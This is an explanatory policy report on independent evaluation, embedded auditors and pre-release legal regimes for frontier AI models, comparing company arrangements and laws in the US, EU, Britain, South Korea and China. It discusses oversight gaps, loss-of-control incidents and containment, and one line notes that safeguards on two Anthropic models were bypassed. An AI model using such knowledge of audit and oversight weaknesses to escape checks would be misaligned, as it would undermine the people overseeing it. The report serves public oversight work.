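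In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this even if its rivals did not. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

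Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

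### The open letter's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some standards the same day. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
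2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even if the findings are unwelcome.
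5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The letter does not prohibit a developer from paying its evaluator. But the rule about other business could be difficult for a consultancy like Accenture, which helps companies and governments adopt AI and may well do so with the products it is evaluating.

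The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan, who opposes most rules aimed at models. Several others run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which would gain work and influence from embedding. That interest is a reason to read the conditions critically but not to dismiss them, because these signatories also know better than most people how a company can obstruct an evaluation.

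### The dispute over publication

On 22 September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly give software makers similar time, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Without a deadline, though, a company could use the principle to delay a report indefinitely.

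Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

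Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

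The companies reasonably worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. To judge how fast a company's research is advancing, an evaluator has to look at the methods behind the advance, which a competitor would like to copy. Reuters' sources said the companies were considering having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

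The trade-secret argument justifies withholding some evidence from the public, but not from a regulator bound by secrecy, and it does not justify letting the company alone decide what counts as a secret. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to resolve disputes over access quickly. The same mediator could rule on redactions.

### What the companies had agreed by December

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

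OpenAI's agreements came a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI also approves each member of the team |
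| Payment | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Editing | No veto; redaction in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
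| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 |

Both evaluators may tell the public how redactions affected their work. METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Anthropic's terms are closer to the open letter, but they are largely untested. For METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, the company could still redact any non-public information, and it redacted heavily. The narrower categories in its terms include model architecture, so they might have allowed many of the same redactions. However, Anthropic did not stop METR from publicly questioning the company's judgement about the early warning threshold.

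Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

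According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo cannot read OpenAI's message system, and this restriction could greatly limit what it can publish. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager ignored a failed test and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need a document that proves it, and the most likely place to find one is the message system. Apollo could still report that OpenAI declined.

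Disputes over Transluce's access or redactions go first to OpenAI's staff and executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. An appeal to the committee is therefore better than none, but it is not independent of OpenAI.

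### Doubts about METR

Some critics question the evaluators' independence as well as their contracts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

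The reply covers the investigation but not METR's new work at OpenAI. American rules would bar an accountant from auditing a company if the accountant's spouse sat on its board. METR could apply the same rule by keeping this investigator off its OpenAI projects. Removing every connection would be harder. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

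Gyges argues that METR is also too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. This last criticism is the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR itself once tried to lower expectations, saying in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

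METR's funding supports its independence. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August update, so it could withstand losing access to any one company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepts free computing from the companies it examines, including tokens from Anthropic that it used mostly for data analysis. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator that needed the free computing to do its work would still depend on those companies.

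Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

### The American testing centre

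A government institute avoids most of these financial ties. The American institute, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been told to answer informally to an office of the White House. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions.

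CAISI had already stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. It also had no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned a few months later. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders cannot judge either without published results.

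CAISI is short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A more independent centre would need a legal duty to publish its findings, a leader with a fixed term, and a budget that officials cannot easily cut. The American agency that crash-tests cars, which the Associated Press offers as a comparison, routinely publishes its data.

### When the audited party pays or certifies itself

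Companies have long hired and paid the accountants who audit their books. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

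A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, gives better evidence than a single scandal of how much payment matters in general. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of payment from that of random assignment or rechecking, but a law on AI audits could adopt all three.

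The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to certify every aircraft design itself, so it lets some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do part of the work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had greatly increased the software's power over the tail after an early safety assessment, and some FAA engineers did not know about the change. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had encountered potential undue pressure.

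Airliners rarely crash even though the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers. But the FAA has decades of engineering standards and can ground an aircraft. An AI company that certified its own models would face neither such standards nor a regulator with that power, so the aviation example gives little support to self-certification of frontier models.

### Paying and supervising auditors

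A levy is the most direct way to stop developers from paying auditors of their choice. The regulator would collect the money and assign the auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. Two second-level audits a year at each of ten developers would cost at least $20 million, which is twice CAISSI's annual budget but only 0.2% of the developers' combined research budgets if each spends $1 billion.

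Brundage and colleagues would let an audit qualify for the third level only if someone other than the developer paid for it. They also suggest that governments clarify which AI risks insurance covers and require AI suppliers to carry it. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate audit. But an insurer's losses are capped, as a developer's are by bankruptcy, so insurance suits moderate, fairly frequent harms better than catastrophes. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from the insurance proposal.

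Accreditation would let a regulator or professional body exclude incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with tiers and specialist endorsements. They also propose standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient firm, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Accreditation alone would do little about auditors' incentives; Arthur Andersen's accountants, for example, were fully qualified.

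To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure still suggests that auditors need inspection and that two decades of it have not solved the problem. An AI version could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would also need protection from the kind of political control that critics fear at CAISI.

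None of these remedies gives an auditor access to the developer's records. That requires a law that makes the developer open them and bars it from dismissing an auditor who finds a problem.

### Whether there are enough auditors

METR spent about 27 person-weeks examining one risk at Anthropic. At that rate, examining four kinds of risk, twice a year, at ten developers would take 2,160 person-weeks, or about 47 people working 46 weeks a year. If each developer instead had a permanent team of six for each kind of risk, the work would take 240 people.

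The current supply is much nearer the first figure. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Including the other teams at the two companies, there are probably a few dozen embedded evaluators at most. Evaluators could probably staff periodic audits at the leading developers fairly soon, but permanent teams everywhere would take years to build. These estimates assume that examining security or biological misuse takes about as much work as examining research, which may be too optimistic.

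Money is less of a constraint than experience. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest comes to $400 million a year, enough for 800 people at $500,000 each. But many of the people with experience gained it at the developers. A long waiting period before they could audit would make auditors more independent but leave fewer of them. Firms new to the field could fill the gap, but Anthropic wants to approve their reports while they learn. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would also limit the supply of auditors, especially if it applied to whole organisations, since METR would then have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

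## What the law requires before release

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires an auditor or regulator to clear a frontier model before its release. Most governments have chosen milder measures. The mildest is voluntary testing, which the US federal government and Britain rely on. The government offers to examine a model, and the developer may decline. Required disclosure is stricter. California, for example, has prohibited developers since January 2026 from releasing a model without publishing certain information. A required outside audit adds an independent check on the developer, and Illinois has enacted one that starts in 2028. The strictest option is required approval, which makes it illegal to release a model without permission. The nearest example is China's registration scheme for public chatbots, which mainly concerns the content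 they produce.

### The European Union

The EU's rules require more than disclosure but less than an audit. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. Article 55 sets the main duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not require an outsider to carry out the evaluation, and no official has to approve the result.

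Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. A developer can use the second exemption if it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and allows for the extra uncertainty. Developers could use this exemption often while experienced evaluators are scarce, and they make the first judgement about who is qualified.

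By the time the model goes on the market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, so the public may start using the model before the office has the details. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

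Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

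Some narrow AI systems face stricter checks before release than frontier models, whose developers need nobody's permission. Vara MG, for example, needed a certificate before its maker could sell it for breast screening. Providers of AI for most other high-risk uses in the AI Act, such as ranking job applicants, check their own products against the requirements. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

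### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

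The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to obey any stricter law, but the report does not treat disclosure as enough.

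The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued them if they judged it wrongly. Amendments in March 2026 dropped the prohibition, leaving a disclosure law that takes effect in January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

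### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 copied much of California's law and added an audit requirement. The bill had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. A commentary by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

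The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

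The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must describe the method, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These rules address several problems with company-hired auditors, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year.

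The Illinois act requires a compliance audit, but the auditor does not have to test any model, and the developer does not have to wait for the audit before releasing one. If a company releases a model in January 2028 and its auditor reports in December, the public will have been using the model for 11 months. The act does not require companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before the public gets them, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reported that it does.

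The auditor also largely accepts the developer's framework as written. The act requires the framework to explain how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not limit how high they may be, so a company could set a lax threshold, follow it and pass. The audit can expose a company that promised a test and skipped it. Breaking one's own framework is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and up to $3 million for each later one.

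Illinois has a filing requirement that resembles a licence but involves no examination of the models. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fee funds the scheme. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

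The act is more useful on internal deployment, because it requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. But it defines a critical safety incident about as narrowly as California does, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably go unreported.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

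The federal government tests models only if developers agree. Under the executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register, developers can give agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The review therefore comes before even a limited release, earlier than many proposals for pre-deployment audits would require. But it covers only hacking ability, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

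The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already noted that such a scheme could fail if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money. Earlier agreements gave a federal agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not require the agency to publish anything about the tests.

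Trusted partners get a powerful model before everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for choosing these partners and proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish some. Without public criteria, a hospital that is refused early access cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked contacts in Washington.

The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Export law restricts who may receive a technology and was not designed as a safety check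 for software with millions of users. Still, the episode shows that federal officials can restrict a frontier model without any audit law, and that a developer may have little warning of what will prompt them to act.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace much of this with a permanent system. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

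- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and would report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with the government and have an annual compliance audit.
- The very largest would also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their precautions continuously.

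The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder than checking compliance. When plausible estimates of the chance of a disaster differ a hundredfold, two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill would at least have someone other than the developer make this judgement, and a federal official would license and oversee the verifiers.

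If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

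The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. According to the summary, the definition covers loss of control even if no one is hurt, so it might well have covered the Hugging Face breach. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during testing.

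In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin. States could still regulate how people use AI and help enforce the federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but considered it harmful on balance because it restricted state laws so broadly. The new bill's narrower restriction partly addresses this objection. For supporters of audits, the exchange looks worthwhile if Congress keeps the verifiers and emergency powers, but much less so if it removes them and keeps the restriction on states.

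The bill is still a proposal. The House sent it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

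### Britain, Australia, South Korea and China

Britain has one of the most experienced government testers, AISI, but no law that obliges developers to give it access. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has since opposed making testing mandatory. AISI has tested leading models before release through voluntary access, though a developer that wanted to hide a problem could refuse.

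In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. These included requirements that developers test their systems before deployment and either assess their own compliance or have an outsider assess it. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set the guardrails aside in favour of existing laws and a new safety institute.

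South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would matter far less to a frontier developer than damage to its reputation.

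China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring approval before release. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice it cannot launch until they accept the registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly cover topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy.

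A model that gives one unacceptable answer in ten can pass, so this test would be nearly useless for preventing rare catastrophes. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The scheme does show that a government can make many companies submit their models before launch. It is much weaker evidence that a government could do the same for the risks of hacking or biological weapons, where testing takes longer and needs scarcer expertise.

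### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What is examined | By whom | When | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | No power to block under the order |
| Britain | Developers that volunteer | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | AISI | Often before release | The developer decides |
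| South Korea | Developers of systems above a compute line | Risks over the system's life | The developer | Throughout | Corrective order, then a small fine |
| California | Mainly large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, under the developer's own framework | The developer | By release | Up to $1 million for breaking the rules |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | The developer | By release | Civil penalties for breaking the rules |
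| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers of these models | Systemic risks | The provider, plus outside evaluators under the Code | Before release and afterwards | Fines; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| EU, narrow high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses or regulated products | Compliance with requirements for that use | The provider, or a certifying body for some products | Before sale | No lawful sale |
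| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | An independent auditor | Every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Compliance; for the largest, whether precautions are adequate | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Every year; continuously for the largest | Daily fines; emergency orders to suspend a model |
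| China | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Mainly content | The provider, with official review | Before launch | No lawful launch |

### Disclosure or approval

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). It also argues that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments. The speed of change is a strong argument against writing a particular test into law. A 2025 law denying approval to any model that could complete AISI's 32-step network attack would have blocked Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, however good the model's safeguards were.

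The argument is weaker against a law that lets an agency choose the tests. The argument also assumes that somebody will act on what developers disclose. Customers can switch to a safer product and journalists can embarrass a company, but neither can do much in the hours after a developer publishes its report and its model together. The Belfer Center found no specific documented response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported. A developer could disclose that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold and still release it without breaking California's law, if the developer's own framework allowed the release.

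Only a power to block release can stop a developer that knows about a danger and wants to release the model anyway. Fines may not deter it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision, but the maximum for a first violation in Illinois would be $1 million. The case for blocking is strongest for open-weight models, because a penalty imposed after release cannot retrieve the weights.

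A government can block releases through licensing or emergency orders. Under licensing, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. Under emergency orders, like those in the FRONTIER Act, the developer may release the model unless the government can show that it is dangerous. Audits are much better at proving that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Strict licensing would therefore require evidence that auditors often cannot supply, and the regulator would have to refuse nearly every model or accept weak assurances. Emergency orders make better use of what audits can establish, but they do nothing about dangers that auditors miss.

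An emergency power is useful before release only if the government learns of the danger in time, and an annual audit would usually come too late. The law could instead require a developer to submit an auditor's findings two or three weeks before release, then let it go ahead unless the regulator objected. This would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which has no waiting period, but milder than a licence, because a slow or underfunded regulator could not delay a model by failing to respond.

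Officials could also abuse any power to block, either to favour a company with political connections or to punish one that had criticised them. This is a good reason to require published criteria, time limits and a right to a hearing. It is a weaker reason to leave the law unchanged, because the letter to Anthropic shows that American officials can already restrict a model, with fewer of these protections than the bill would provide. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by following the bill's procedure.

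It is reasonable to start with disclosure and add stronger powers later if the first laws establish what the later ones will depend on. The Illinois law will create regular work for auditors and a public record of their reports. But legislators may think an annual compliance audit has solved the problem, especially if people believe, as PYMNTS reported, that it already proves each model safe.

### One country acting alone

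If one country blocks a model, people elsewhere can still use it. A hacker abroad could, for example, use it to attack a hospital in the country that blocked it. Blocking an open-weight model would barely limit its use even within that country. A strict country could also lose investment, and its citizens would have to wait for tools already available elsewhere.

Large jurisdictions have considerable influence over AI developers. Most developers of the largest models are American, so the United States can regulate them where they are based. The EU can regulate foreign developers because few of them want to give up the European market. A small country has neither advantage, and a developer might choose not to release its model there.

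Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a six-month American review could let Chinese open-weight models catch up while American models wait for approval. A fixed deadline for reviews is therefore important for any country that acts first.

This problem affects disclosure and audits less than it affects approval. People in Kenya can read a report that a developer published to satisfy California, and a fault that an American auditor finds can be repaired for everyone. Countries could share the work by accepting one another's audits. Illinois does something similar domestically, letting developers comply with its act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits. If countries accepted one another's audits on a similar condition, developers would not have to repeat the same tests for each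 regulator, and the country with the weakest rules would not be rewarded.
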